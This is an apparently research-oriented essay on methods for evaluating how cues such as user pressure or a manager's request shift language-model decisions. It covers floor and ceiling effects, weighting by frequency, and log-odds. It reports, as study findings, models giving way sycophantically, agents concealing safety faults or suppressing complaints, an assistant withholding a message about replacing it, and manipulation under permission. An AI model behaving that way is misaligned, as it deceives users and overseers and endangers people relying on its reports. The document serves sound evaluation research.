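Screening every scenario for every model takes a lot of work in a large comparison. A simpler approach is to keep all the results and flag those that a floor effect may have distorted. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) did this with 106 models. Each model gave yes-or-no answers about 20 everyday choices, such as which name to give a cat or which job to take. The cue was a tag like "right?" at the end of a statement, and the baseline was how often the model agreed with a neutral question. Parikh flagged any model that agreed with fewer than 10% of the neutral questions and left it out of claims about the direction of the cue's effect.

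The flag applies to one wording of the question at a time. In the study's results table, it covers 11 of 106 models when the question mentions only one option, 20 of 103 when it names both, and none when the user simply asks whether to go with an option. Claude Haiku 4.5 shows why flagging each wording separately matters. When the user added "right?", its agreement fell from 24% to 4% in the first wording and from 59% to 8% in the third. With both options named, it fell only from 2% to 0%, which makes it look as if the tag had no effect.

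Leaving out the flagged models changed one of the study's findings. In the wording that named both options, newer models within a family seemed to resist the tag more, with a rank correlation of −0.32 between release order and shift (p = 0.02). Without the flagged models, the correlation was −0.13 (p = 0.41). Counting a flagged model's zero shift as a measured zero can produce a trend that isn't there. In the first wording, the trend remained even without the flagged models.

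The rule checks only for floor effects, so GPT-3.5-Turbo passed with a neutral rate of 91%, which the tag raised to 95%. With both options named, the same model's rate went from 56% to 85%. A matching ceiling flag at 90% would have caught this. The rule also uses a model's average over all 20 choices, which can hide one-sided answers to individual questions.

In Parikh's data, a neutral rate 10 points higher went with a shift about 4 points more negative across wordings. Some of that relationship could be due to chance, because the shift is calculated by subtracting the same neutral rate. If the neutral rate is too high by chance, the shift is too low by the same amount. To check for this, Parikh took the neutral rate from half of the replies and the shift from the other half. The relationship was nearly as strong, so chance error in the shared neutral rate doesn't explain it.

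### Rechecking a result away from the ceiling

Another light method is to analyse all the items, then repeat the analysis without those on which the model was nearly certain. Hu and Qu (2026) did this in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, a study of models that abandon correct answers. Six small open models answered multiple-choice questions, read a text that asserted a wrong answer six times, and answered again. The models gave up 66.5% of their correct answers when the text named no speaker and 79.4%, or 12.9 points more, when it attributed the assertions to a panel of expert professors.

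For the recheck, Hu and Qu kept only questions on which the model's first answer had a probability below 90%. On these questions, the panel added 11.0 points (4.7 to 17.2). The filter is fair because it uses answers from before any pressure and applies equally to every version of the text. It also uses the probabilities directly, so sampling chance doesn't affect which questions pass.

The recheck also measured two parts of the cue separately. Putting the label "Expert" in front of each assertion added 1.9 points, and raised the rate in 13 of 41 combinations of model and dataset. The sentence introducing a panel of professors added another 8.8 points, so most of the apparent deference to experts came from the introduction.

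Another ceiling effect probably explains why the panel's effect didn't grow once the firmest answers were removed. The panel adds to the effect of the text without a speaker, so the baseline that matters is the rate for that text, which the filter raised from 66.5% to 77.3%. In log-odds, the panel's effect is about 0.7 on all the questions and 0.8 on the less certain ones, though these figures are rough because they come from pooled rates.

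A smaller comparison in the same study, which varied only a clause about the source of the assertions, hit this ceiling. On the less certain questions, the models abandoned every correct answer both when no source was given and when the source was "an expert". The rate was already 100% without a source, so citing an expert could not raise it. Filtering on the model's first answer doesn't prevent this, so the evaluator also has to check the abandonment rate in the baseline condition, before adding the cue.

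## What results from near-indifference scenarios say about other situations

An evaluator can accurately measure a shift near a model's indifference point, without any selection error, and still learn little about the cue's effect elsewhere. Problems arise when the evaluator uses the same figure to show that the cue has any influence, to estimate how much it changes behaviour in ordinary use, and to judge whether it could overturn a firm decision.

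In the factory example, the manager's message raises the agent's omissions of the 34-litre leak from 50% to 77%. This is strong evidence that the message has some influence, and a near-indifference scenario is the best place to look for it. But most of a factory's faults may be ones that the agent would nearly always report or nearly always leave out, so the average effect over a year could be far smaller than 27 percentage points. The result also doesn't show whether the message could ever get the agent to conceal a failed pressure valve. The evaluator could extend the logistic curve to both cases, but the curve assumes that the message's push is constant, and the ladder tested that assumption only for leaks between 10 and 50 litres.

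Testing only firm decisions causes the opposite mistake. Yao and colleagues point out that a released chat model may hold its answers more firmly than its base model, and so change them less often, while giving a user's claims just as much weight. An evaluator who saw only the lower rate of change would wrongly conclude that the chat model was harder to influence.

### Eleven models and a user who disagrees

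Huang and Zhang's moral stories are relevant to all three uses. Eleven commercial models each judged all 240 stories 21 times. The researchers then replayed the conversation with one of the model's own majority verdicts in place, added a line from the user, and asked for a final answer. In the main comparison, the user claimed to be fairly confident of the opposite verdict. A matched version was identical except that it omitted this line. The shift is the difference between the two versions in how often the model changed its verdict.

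The twin matters most on close stories, because an undecided model may change its verdict just because someone asks again. If its second answer were independent of its first, it would change its verdict on a 50–50 story half the time, even without pressure. In practice, the models mostly stuck to the answer already in the conversation, even on close stories, which left room for shifts of more than 50 points.

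Averaged over ten of the models, the gap between close stories and those a model had always judged the same way was about 40 points. When the user objected without naming a verdict, the gap was 36.5 points. The table shows the three models that the user's opinion moved most. "Near the indifference point" means a boundary proximity of at least 0.35.

| Model | Shift on all stories (points) | Shift near the indifference point (points) | Share of the total from stories always judged the same way |
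|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 65.1 | 53.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 91.7 | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | about 18 | 38.3 | 59.5% |

The near-indifference shift is 1.7 times the overall shift for GPT-5 mini, about 2.1 times for GPT-5.6-Luna and 3.6 times for Sonnet 5, so no single ratio would convert one into the other. The top two models also switch order, with GPT-5 mini moving most over the whole set and Sonnet 5 moving most on close stories. Sonnet 5 had only ten close stories, but even the low end of its 95% interval, 78 points, is above GPT-5 mini's estimate.

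The shift was still 17.5 points on stories that Sonnet 5 had always judged the same way. In one of them, the narrator pours water on someone's open wound to remove bacteria. The model called this acceptable in all 21 first answers, and again when Huang and Zhang asked for a final verdict without the extra line, but it switched to "wrong" when the user disagreed.

It is harder to say how firm such verdicts were. On the logistic curve, a shift of 92 points requires a push of at least 6.3 log-odds, which would make a verdict that otherwise changes about once in 500 repeats change about half the time. Twenty-one identical answers are too few to distinguish a verdict that firm from a less firm one. The 17.5 points may therefore come mostly from stories with moderate leads, while the firmest verdicts stayed the same. A longer pilot on those stories would help settle this.

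Claude Opus 5 did not change its verdict at any distance from its indifference point. GPT-6 Astra, which Huang and Zhang added after fixing their main tests, changed its verdict in 2 of 24,000 replays. For a model as unmoved as Opus 5, results from stories near the indifference point do support a conclusion about the other stories. A cue that can't tip a nearly undecided model is too weak to overturn a firm verdict, unless it acts as an override.

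The size of the shift also depended on the kind of pressure. GPT-5 mini moved 38.1 points when the user stated the opposite verdict but only 4.7 when the user objected without naming one. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 13.1 and 21.7 points, respectively. The ten models' rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of −0.01. When the models had to answer yes or no, the correlation rose to 0.65.

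The task mattered just as much. Huang and Zhang gave six of the models arithmetic puzzles, with many questions close to each model's indifference point. Near that point, the same opinion line shifted GPT-5 mini's decisions by 65 points on moral stories and about 4 on arithmetic. It shifted Haiku 4.5's decisions only modestly on moral stories but by about 70 points on arithmetic. A near-indifference result for one cue and task is therefore weak evidence about another cue or task, even when the decisions are equally close to indifference.

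### The weighted total

To estimate a cue's effect over a whole set of cases, the evaluator groups the cases by how one-sided the model's baseline decision is. The evaluator then multiplies the shift in each group by that group's share of the cases, and adds up the results:

total = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₖΔₖ

Here w is a group's share, Δ is its shift, and k is the number of groups. The table below applies the formula to Sonnet 5. The story counts in the first two rows and the shift in the second row are approximate because they were calculated from rounded figures in the study.

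| Sonnet 5's first answers | Stories | Shift (points) | Contribution to the total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | about 212 | 17.5 | 15.4 |
| In between | about 18 | about 80 | 6.3 |
| Near the indifference point | 10 | 91.7 | 3.8 |
| All | 240 | 25.5 | 25.5 |

Although the close stories have the largest shift, they contribute the least because there are only ten of them. The 25.5-point figure isn't an estimate for ordinary use either, because the stories come from a research collection of everyday moral situations and weren't sampled in proportion to what users ask about.

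The factory agent shows how badly a test tuned to near-indifference can misjudge a cue's effect in other situations. Suppose that, when the manager writes, 80% of reports concern an obvious fault that the agent would omit 1% of the time, 15% concern a less clear fault that it would omit 10% of the time, and 5% concern a close call. The table compares a cue that applies a push of +1 to every decision with a cue that overrides the decision in 5% of runs.

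| Kind of fault | Share of reports | Baseline rate | Shift from the push (points) | Shift from the override (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 80% | 1% | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Less clear | 15% | 10% | 13.2 | 4.5 |
| Close call | 5% | 50% | 23.1 | 2.5 |
| Weighted total | 100% | | 4.5 | 4.8 |

An evaluator who tested only close calls would report an effect of 23 points for the push, about five times its average of 4.5, and 2.5 points for the override, about half its average. The two cues cause nearly the same number of extra omissions on average, but this test would make the push look about nine times as strong as the override.

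Two cues can cause about the same number of omissions but different amounts of harm. Obvious faults account for 1.3 of the 4.5 points with the push and 4.0 of the 4.8 points with the override. If those faults include failed pressure valves, the override is much more dangerous than the push. To estimate the harm from each cue, an evaluator can multiply each group's contribution by the average harm of an omission in that group.

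### Certain and uncertain answers to exam questions

A similar pattern appears on questions with known answers. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked seven models multiple-choice questions about medicine, economics and business. They put each question to six of the models 100 times and to GPT-5.4 50 times, and measured how much the answers varied by their entropy:

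H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of runs that gave each answer. H is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 if two answers split evenly. Guo and colleagues then gave the model a four-option version of the question, let it choose, offered a fifth option that was wrong, and asked it to keep its answer or switch. The table gives the average rate of switching over the seven models.

| Questions | Switched when H was 0 | Switched when H was above 0 |
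|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Models differed widely, which the averages don't show. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched 7.0% of the time when it had been certain and 77.2% when it had not. On business questions, Olmo 3.1 32B switched about 5% of the time in both cases.

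Llama's overall rate in economics was 9.9%. Together with the other two rates, this implies that it was uncertain about only 4% of the questions, and that about two thirds of its switches came from questions where its answer had never varied. As with Sonnet 5, a large effect on a few uncertain cases added less to the total than a small effect on many certain ones.

Guo and colleagues also attributed the wrong option to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists, which generally increased switching. In economics, they report that this made Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen 2.5 32B switch more often when they were certain. For GPT-5.4, it changed only how steeply switching rose with uncertainty. To see that difference, an evaluator would need both questions the model is certain about and questions it is uncertain about.

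They call switching under certainty "pure sycophancy" and treat switching under uncertainty as a separate behaviour caused by gaps in the model's knowledge. In 1955, the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard drew a similar distinction between conforming to meet other people's expectations and conforming because others may know better. Separating the two rates is useful, but the main test doesn't fully support the labels. Its neutral prompt asked the model to consider another option, so no user had endorsed the wrong answer. The test also had no version that asked again without a new option, so it can't show how much of the switching came from pressure. And a model can give the same answer 100 times on weak grounds, so reconsidering may be sensible even then.

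The share of uncertain questions ranged from about 4% to about 75%, depending on the model and the subject. These questions came from exams, so an evaluator can't weight results for ordinary use by these shares.

### Breaking a tie and overriding a judgment

Researchers can agree on all these figures and still disagree about which ones matter. Huang and Zhang argue that an average over many easy cases understates a model's susceptibility on ambiguous decisions. An agent facing such a decision is near its indifference point, where the effect is several times the average. Their argument is strong when simple rules settle the routine cases and the agent gets the rest. For example, a lender that uses software to approve the clear applications might send its AI agent mostly borderline ones.

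The opposing view is that a cue's ability to break a tie shows little about whether it can override a judgment. When two options are almost equal, nearly anything can decide between them, including an option's letter or its place in a list. Letting a cue decide may also be harmless, or even right. Guo and colleagues suggest that an assistant to a physician should give weight to its own uncertainty and accept expert correction, while a tool for patients should hold its position more firmly.

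An evaluator can test part of this objection by making irrelevant changes to the same near-indifference scenarios, such as adding a message about parking or reordering the inspection results. If the manager's request changes the omission rate by 27 percentage points and the irrelevant changes shift it by only 2, the request has its own effect. If both shift it by 20 points, the change reflects only the scenario's instability.

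A model may be indifferent between two actions that people don't consider equally good. If an agent is indifferent about reporting a leak that every inspector would report, its baseline is already a problem, and a message that makes it less likely to report makes things worse. Tipping a close decision is harmless only if the evaluator also considers the two actions about equally good.

A model may also change its answer because it has reconsidered the problem. On arithmetic questions, where Huang and Zhang knew the right answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers 51 points more often than correct ones under pressure from a fairly confident user. Most of this effect came from replies in which the model visibly recalculated. Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without showing any work, and gave up correct answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. Measuring only how often answers changed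 would have made both models appear to give way to the user. When no right answer exists, as with many close moral decisions, an evaluator can't check whether the changes were corrections.

Which side is right depends on how often close decisions arise in a particular use and how much damage the wrong choice does there. The near-indifference shift may be close to the average effect for the lender, but it may have little to do with the main danger in a factory where almost every serious fault is obvious.

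### Sherif's light and Asch's lines

Two classic series of experiments on people took opposite approaches to ambiguity. Muzafer Sherif, a social psychologist, made his task as ambiguous as he could. In a completely dark room, a stationary point of light seems to move, and people can see nothing else to help them judge how far. In Sherif's *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception* (1935), 19 people each estimated the distance 100 times while alone. Their median estimates ranged from 0.36 to 9.62 inches. When people made their estimates in groups of two or three, the medians converged.

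Sherif also told 20 students in Ankara that the light would move to the right, or to the left. Of 1,000 reported movements, 837 fell in the quarter of the circle around the suggested direction. About 250 would have fallen there if the directions had been random, but Sherif had no matched group without a suggestion for comparison.

Sherif chose the light because people's judgments of it were easy to influence. In *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes*, he wrote that unstructured stimuli are "especially useful in getting positive results" in experiments on suggestion. In the same article, he said he was using the light only to show a general psychological tendency, not to describe how norms form in real life. *A Study in Ego Functioning*, a later article on experiments with this light, calls for a constant effort to relate laboratory situations to life, to avoid artifacts "good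 only on paper". Sherif's restraint also suits near-indifference tests of AI models.

In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) tested whether students would go along with a group when the facts were plain. He asked them which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The wrong lines differed by at least three quarters of an inch, and people under ordinary conditions made mistakes less than 1% of the time. Each student heard a group of six to eight others, all working for Asch, agree on a wrong line in 12 of 18 rounds. The 123 students went along with the group in 36.8% of those rounds.

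Asch found a strong influence even with a baseline near the floor. His result showed that social pressure could make people contradict what they could plainly see. Sherif's 837 judgments could not have shown this, because his students had no clear answer to contradict.

The floor may have hidden a weaker influence, though. With a single opponent, students were wrong only 3.6% of the time, and Asch concluded that one person swayed them little. From a baseline of 1%, that is an increase of about 1.3 log-odds, which would raise a 50% baseline by about 29 percentage points. The conversion is rough because the figures pool many different people, but it still casts doubt on Asch's conclusion.

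Asch also varied the size of the group's error, making it steadily more obvious in the hope of reaching a point where every student would reject it. He never found one. Some people still yielded when the lines differed by seven inches. Moving away from the indifference point in this way directly tests whether a cue can overturn a firm decision.

Some of the students who yielded were not overriding their own judgment. Asch interviewed every student afterwards and called the interviews an indispensable source of evidence (Asch, 1952, *Group Pressure and the Modification of Judgments*). Some who yielded had quickly decided that they were wrong and the group was right, while others went along to avoid spoiling the results. About a quarter of the students never yielded, and some of them had come to believe the group but felt obliged to report what they saw. People can therefore give the same answer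 for different reasons, even on an unambiguous task.

Asch's students faced a unanimous group in public, while Sherif's heard a suggestion from the experimenter, so the gap between 84% and 37% doesn't measure the effect of ambiguity alone. One of Sherif's findings also supports studying close decisions. People who first judged the light in a group tended to keep the group's standard when they later judged it alone. Influence on a question with no clear answer can last after its source is gone, which would make it matter more than if it changed only one close decision.

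### How tuning changes a scenario

Moving a decision to the indifference point can also make the scenario less realistic. To make the factory agent undecided about reporting the pressure valve, the evaluator could add that a report will close the plant and cut off a hospital's only supply of oxygen. The baseline might then reach 50%, but the agent now faces a choice between two disasters, which rarely happens in real factories. Replacing the valve with a small leak would be more realistic, but it would remove the harm that made the test worth running.

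Extreme stakes can also change how a model interprets the situation. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), AI agents made audit judgments while a partner or a client's chief financial officer pushed for a different estimate. Some messages added an inducement, such as a hint of promotion or a job. In every setting, a message with an inducement moved the agents' estimates less than the same message without one. Adding a filler sentence also weakened the message, so part of the reduction came from length or form. The closed models almost always identified the financial officer's job hint as a threat to their independence, and in most trials they reported it. An incentive this blatant may resemble a textbook warning, and an evaluator who adds blatant stakes to balance a scenario may trigger the same reaction.

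Screening has a similar effect without changing any text, because it removes the cases where the model chooses most consistently. Reblitz-Richardson's screen dropped scenarios in which the model rarely or never chose the violation, and these may well include the ones with the clearest harms. An evaluator who reports that a model "conceals safety faults under pressure" should say how serious the faults were, for example whether they were failed valves or damp patches.

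A tuned scenario may also look like a test. A message with precise figures, two balanced options and no irrelevant detail resembles an exam question more than an ordinary work email. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B the same tasks in exam-like and everyday wording. The exam wording lengthened the model's reasoning by hundreds of characters, sometimes by more than 1,000, and made the model less likely to give only the answer when asked to. Accuracy improved only slightly or inconsistently. Praising caution reduced confident mistakes, and praising competence made answers shorter and riskier.

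The study covered only one small open model and did not test contrived stakes, so it shows only that such wording can matter. In a behavioural-shift test, if both versions of a scenario look equally artificial, the comparison between them is still fair, but it may not carry over to real work. If the cue itself makes the scenario look like a test, as an improper request from a manager might, the shift includes the model's reaction to being tested. Putting the same decision in a realistic folder of documents and comparing the two shifts would give some indication of the problem.

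### A graded set weighted by frequency

The remedy is to keep the close scenarios and add the cases that tuning leaves out. The evaluator could do this for the factory agent as follows.

1. Collect a sample of real inspection reports without looking at how the model handles them.
2. Run each case without the cue, and group the cases by baseline rate, from those where the agent always reports the fault to those where it never does.
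3. Record each group's share of the sample. These shares are the weights.
4. Choose scenarios from every group. If close cases are rare, add tuned ones, but leave the weights as they are.
5. Measure the shift in each group with fresh runs, and publish the groups separately.
6. Calculate the weighted total, and keep the firm cases with the worst possible harm as a separate result.

The sample should come from situations in which the cue could plausibly occur. Managers probably ask for omissions selectively, perhaps mainly when a fault is expensive or embarrassing. The average effect also describes only reports where the manager writes. If that happens once in 50 reports, an average effect of 4.5 points becomes 0.09 points over all reports.

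An evaluator who wants to find out whether the cue has any influence should put most of the runs in the close group. For estimating the weighted total, the largest group needs the most precision. In the example with a push of +1, about 1,400 runs per condition on obvious faults would measure their shift to within 1 point. About 410 runs per condition on less clear faults and 480 on close calls would give margins of 5 and 6 points. The margin on the total would then be about 1.1 points, with very little of it coming from the close calls. Variation between scenarios would widen all these margins.

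Cases where the model's baseline decision is firm need to be tested separately, because even a small omission rate can matter there. If 300 runs with the manager's message produce no omissions, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. That may be low enough for a factory with two valve failures a year but too high for a company that inspects 100,000 valves.

Evaluators often have no sample of real use and have to guess the weights. Trying several plausible mixes shows how much the total depends on that guess. If close calls make up 15% of the factory's reports instead of 5%, and obvious faults make up 70%, the total rises from 4.5 to 6.6 points. If the evaluator publishes the shift for each group, a reader who knows a different factory can recalculate the total with that factory's shares.

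## Measuring shifts when baselines differ or cannot be moved

Suppose two models do the factory task with the same leaking pipe. The manager's message raises model A's omission rate from 50% to 73% and model B's from 5% to 20%. Model A shifts more in percentage points (23 against 15), but model B shifts more in log-odds (about 1.6 against 1.0). An evaluator could therefore defend either answer about which model the manager influences more.

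Percentage points measure the change in how often a behaviour occurs. If each model writes 1,000 reports about this leak, the message causes 230 extra omissions by model A and 150 by model B. A factory owner choosing between the models should use those figures and the total omissions, which are 730 for A and 200 for B.

Log-odds measure how far the message moves each model's preference, so we can use them to predict its effect at another baseline. For a leak that model B omits half the time, a push of 1.6 would raise its omission rate to 83%, above model A's 73%. For a leak that model A omits 5% of the time, a push of 1.0 would raise its omission rate to only 12%, below model B's 20%. Log-odds therefore suit the question of which model would move further from the same baseline, provided that each model's push stays constant across baselines.

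The ranking reverses again if the message instead works as an override, meaning that in some share of runs the model obeys it whatever it would otherwise have chosen. That share is the shift divided by the distance from the baseline to 100%, which is 23/50 (46%) for model A and 15/95 (16%) for model B.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 23 points | 15 points | How many more omissions occur in this scenario? |
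| Push | 1.0 | 1.6 | Which model would move further from a shared baseline, if the push is constant? |
| Override rate | 46% | 16% | How often does the model obey regardless, if the cue is an override? |
| Ratio of omission rates | 1.5 | 4.0 | How many times more common do omissions become? |

The ratio in the last row also depends on which action the evaluator counts. If the evaluator counts reported leaks instead of omitted ones, the reporting rate falls to 54% of its old level for model A and 84% for model B, so model A now appears to change more. The change in log-odds is the same size either way.

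Each model needs a second baseline to show whether a push or an override better describes the message's effect. At a 5% baseline, the message would raise model A's rate to 12% if it acts as a constant push and to 49% if it acts as an override. A hundred runs would easily distinguish these two rates.

Ranking the models by the size of their shifts takes many more runs than detecting either shift. With 100 runs in each condition, the difference between the two models' shifts could be due to chance on both scales. To detect that difference with the usual 80% power, the evaluator would need about 800 runs per condition for each model if shifts are measured in percentage points, and about 900 if they are measured in log-odds.

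### Comparing cues at equal lead

The same problem arises when researchers compare a model before and after training. Yao and colleagues studied when in training language models start to drop correct answers after a user suggests a wrong one. They tested 13 saved versions of open models from five families, ranging from base models to released assistants, on four sets of multiple-choice questions.

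Each model answered every question twice, once with the question alone and once after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". Both times, the lead was calculated from the model's probabilities for the option letters. The push was how much the lead fell when the sentence was added.

For example, a model might give the correct answer a probability of 90% and the wrong answer B 5%, a lead of ln(90/5), or 2.9. If the suggestion changes these probabilities to 60% and 35%, the lead falls to 0.5, so the push is 2.4. The correct answer is still the most probable, so a count of changed answers would show no effect.

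Yao and colleagues then took the questions that a model answered correctly on its own, ranked them by lead, and divided them into five equal groups. Within each group they compared the effects of 40 sentences that named an option, each attributed to a speaker such as the user, a stranger or a professor. Every sentence was tested on the same questions, so differences in the model's leads can't explain why one sentence had a larger effect than another.

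Training as an assistant multiplied the typical lead by 2 to 20, depending on the family and the dataset, while accuracy on the main dataset changed by only a few points. The larger leads explain why the assistants changed their answers less often than their base models when the suggestion came with the question, even though the suggestion influenced them at least as strongly. The rate of changed answers depends on both the size of the lead and the strength of the suggestion's influence.

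Training also mostly preserved the order of the cues. Yao and colleagues picked ten comparisons, such as a professor against a stranger who is nearly always wrong, and found that the base model and its released version ranked the pair the same way in 196 of 200 cases.

As a control, the study used the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing. It still produced between half and all of the shift that a professor's statement did, so much of the apparent deference is a response to seeing the letter. The same problem can arise in matched twins. In the factory test, the twin with a message about parking removes both the request and the mention of the leak. A message that mentions the leak but asks for nothing would be a stricter comparison.

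On questions they knew, the trained versions followed the user's suggestion 12% to 52% of the time when it came first, but 61% to 100% of the time when it came as a reply to the model's answer. When the suggestion came as a reply, the released Qwen2.5 model followed it on about a quarter of its firmest fifth of answers, while every trained version of OLMo-2 followed it on all of them. Grouping answers by lead explains much of Qwen2.5's behaviour but none of OLMo-2's. OLMo-2 is also at a ceiling there, so its rate couldn't rise even if a more forceful reply had more influence.

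Log-odds also have a weakness when used to compare models. If training doubled every difference between a model's scores, the lead and the push would both double, but the same suggestions would still change the same answers. The push grew several-fold from base to released model in three of the five families, and some of that growth may reflect sharper scores rather than more deference. Dividing the push by the lead avoids this problem. In the example above, the suggestion removed about 80% of the lead, and doubling all the scores would not change that percentage.

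Comparing two models at equal lead also requires both to have questions with that lead. Base versions of Llama and Qwen had typical leads of 2 to 5 at every size, while the smallest released Qwen2.5 model had typical leads of 11 to 12 in chat. Many of its answers have leads that no answer from the base model matches.

### Fitting one model to many baselines

Letter probabilities help little with an agent that writes emails or works through a folder of alerts. Järviniemi and colleagues had to count actions instead, for 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces. In each workplace, the model could do something that people there would not want. For example, an AI spam filter could mark a security alert as spam, and an assistant could hold back a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant.

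The baselines differed widely. GPT-5 took no unsanctioned action in ten of the eleven workplaces, while Llama 3.3 70B took one in 7,107 of 7,118 runs of a single task. In that task, the model reviewed transcripts for signs of cheating and recommended whether to deploy another model. Many models failed to read all the transcripts, so a high rate on this task isn't good evidence of bad intent.

The researchers varied twelve factors independently of one another. They called six of them strategic, because these affect whether an unsanctioned action would serve an AI's goals:

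- whether the AI has a stated goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what people want
- whether someone threatens to replace or restrict the AI
- whether people will review its actions
- whether the action would work
- whether people can read its reasoning

The other six were instructions against misaligned behaviour, instructions about acting independently, instructions about how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the label on the model's reasoning section.

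They then fitted this equation:

log-odds of an unsanctioned action = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂

Each c is the amount that one factor adds at its current setting. The intercept b sets the baseline and has a separate value for each combination of model and workplace. An analysis that pools several models uses the same c values for all of them. A factor that doubles the odds would take one model from 5% to 9.5% and another from 50% to 67%, and both results would support the same estimate of c.

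The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a goal conflict, discouraging actions that people would disapprove of, and telling the model to act independently or to consult someone. When goals and goal conflicts had a clear effect, it was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Strategic factors accounted for slightly more than half of what the equation explained. Whether the action would work made little difference, which Järviniemi and colleagues take as some evidence that the models weren't strongly driven by consequences.

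A combination with no unsanctioned actions provides almost no information about the factors, because the equation can fit it with a very low intercept, whatever the values of c. Järviniemi and colleagues kept such combinations in the data but chose the number of runs to reduce uncertainty as much as possible. GPT-5.2, for instance, had 8,587 runs in a workplace where it took the unsanctioned action 2% of the time, and roughly 1,000 in most of the workplaces where it never did. They reweighted the results so that each model counted equally. They left six models out of the chart comparing strategic and other factors, because the estimates for those models mostly reflected the assumptions built into the analysis.

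Those assumptions are Bayesian priors, which state what values are plausible before seeing the data. The prior for each effect was centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 log-odds. It keeps an estimate finite when one setting has no unsanctioned actions, but the size of the estimate then depends on the prior. In a workplace where a user asked for an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, the Claude 4.5 models practically never took the unsanctioned action without a goal conflict. The data are enough to establish that the conflict had a large effect there, but not how large it was in log-odds.

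That workplace also shows why it is risky to assume that a factor has the same effect in every workplace. When Järviniemi and colleagues removed it and three others where it was debatable whether the actions were really unsanctioned, the effects of goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models. In the chip scenario, the Claude models often asked the user for confirmation instead of sending the email, which may have been a sensible response to the conflict. The researchers acknowledge that letting each factor's effect vary between workplaces would be more principled, but this would need many more than eleven workplaces.

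Järviniemi and colleagues had rewritten workplace scenarios until models sometimes misbehaved. This risks circular analysis, which means using the same results to build a test and to confirm its hypothesis. If a researcher adjusts a scenario containing a threat to the AI until the model misbehaves, removing the threat will tend to lower the count of misbehavior even if the threat has no effect, because of the same regression to the mean that affects screened scenarios. To limit this risk, they tried out each change on randomly drawn settings of the factors and on randomly chosen models.

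The protection was incomplete, because the researchers more often drew the settings they expected to cause trouble. A goal conflict, for example, was present in 75% of draws. They consider the remaining bias minor, but say it is unclear how well results from workplaces built to elicit misbehaviour apply to natural ones.

### When the scenario has to stay as it is

Sometimes the evaluator can't change the scenario because it has to match a real deployment. For example, a company may want to know whether its own agent, with its own instructions and tools, would leave a failed pressure valve out of a report if a manager asked. Testing a smaller fault would bring the baseline nearer to 50%, but it wouldn't show the company what the agent would do about the failed valve.

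If n runs produce no omissions, the highest omission rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is about 3/n. This approximates the earlier calculation for pilots and works well from about 20 runs. For 300 runs, the limit is 1%. Lowering it to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 runs without an omission. A single omission in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%.

If neither version produces an omission in 300 runs, the message can have raised the rate by at most about 1 percentage point. The push could still be arbitrarily large. For example, if the baseline rate were one in a million and the message raised it to 0.9%, the push would be about 9 in log-odds. The evaluator can therefore say that the message has little effect on behaviour in this scenario, but not that it has little influence on the model's preference.

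The limit also applies only to the mix of conditions that produced the clean record. GPT-5's ten clean workplaces had between 317 and 793 runs each, which gives limits between about 0.4% and 1%. But some settings of a factor appeared in only 5% of runs, or about 16 runs in the smallest workplace. A clean record over 16 runs is compatible with a misbehavior rate of 17%, so an instruction used that rarely could have made GPT-5 misbehave one time in ten and easily gone unnoticed.

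If the model answers with a single letter, its answer probabilities can reveal a shift too small to detect with any realistic number of runs. In one format that Yao and colleagues tested, a user's suggestion pushed the released Qwen2.5 14B model 0.75 log-odds toward a wrong answer, when the correct answer led by 10.4. If the model chose only between those two answers, the suggestion would raise the rate of the wrong one from about 3 to 6 in 100,000. Detecting that by repeated sampling would take about 640,000 runs per condition. The probabilities show that the suggestion has some influence, but far too little to matter for that answer.

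The evaluator could use a graded outcome, scoring how prominently and seriously the agent describes the valve rather than only whether the valve appears in the report. An agent that never omits the valve might still move it from the first paragraph to a footnote when the manager asks.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, show how a graded outcome and a yes-or-no outcome can diverge. Eight models each scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as acceptance. In one condition, the prompt also said that the text was a revision and gave a randomly drawn earlier score below 4. This lowered DeepSeek-R1's average score by 0.27 and Qwen2.5-7B's by 0.23. But acceptances, which change only when a score crosses the threshold, fell by only 4.4 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and by 8.9 for Qwen2.5-7B.

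Graded outcomes can also reach a ceiling if the model doesn't use the middle of the scale. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six models in six tasks, with instructions that ranged from requiring honesty to permitting manipulation. In one task, a committee member with a private tie to one of four candidates rated them all from 0 to 20. With permission to manipulate, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its own candidate an average of 19.7 points above comparable candidates. The largest possible gap was 20 points, so this condition couldn't show whether a stronger incentive would have had more effect.

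The same study had a floor in another task, where models sorted an inbox after a hint that the company would prefer certain complaints to disappear. Claude Opus 4.7 showed no suppression in nearly every condition, even when the instructions explicitly allowed it to hide those messages. Llama 3.3 70B had a suppression rate of 0.72 with that permission. The two models clearly differ, but the evidence that the permission had no effect on Claude is weaker, because each model sorted only 36 inboxes under each instruction, and finding no suppression in 36 runs is compatible with a true rate of 8%.

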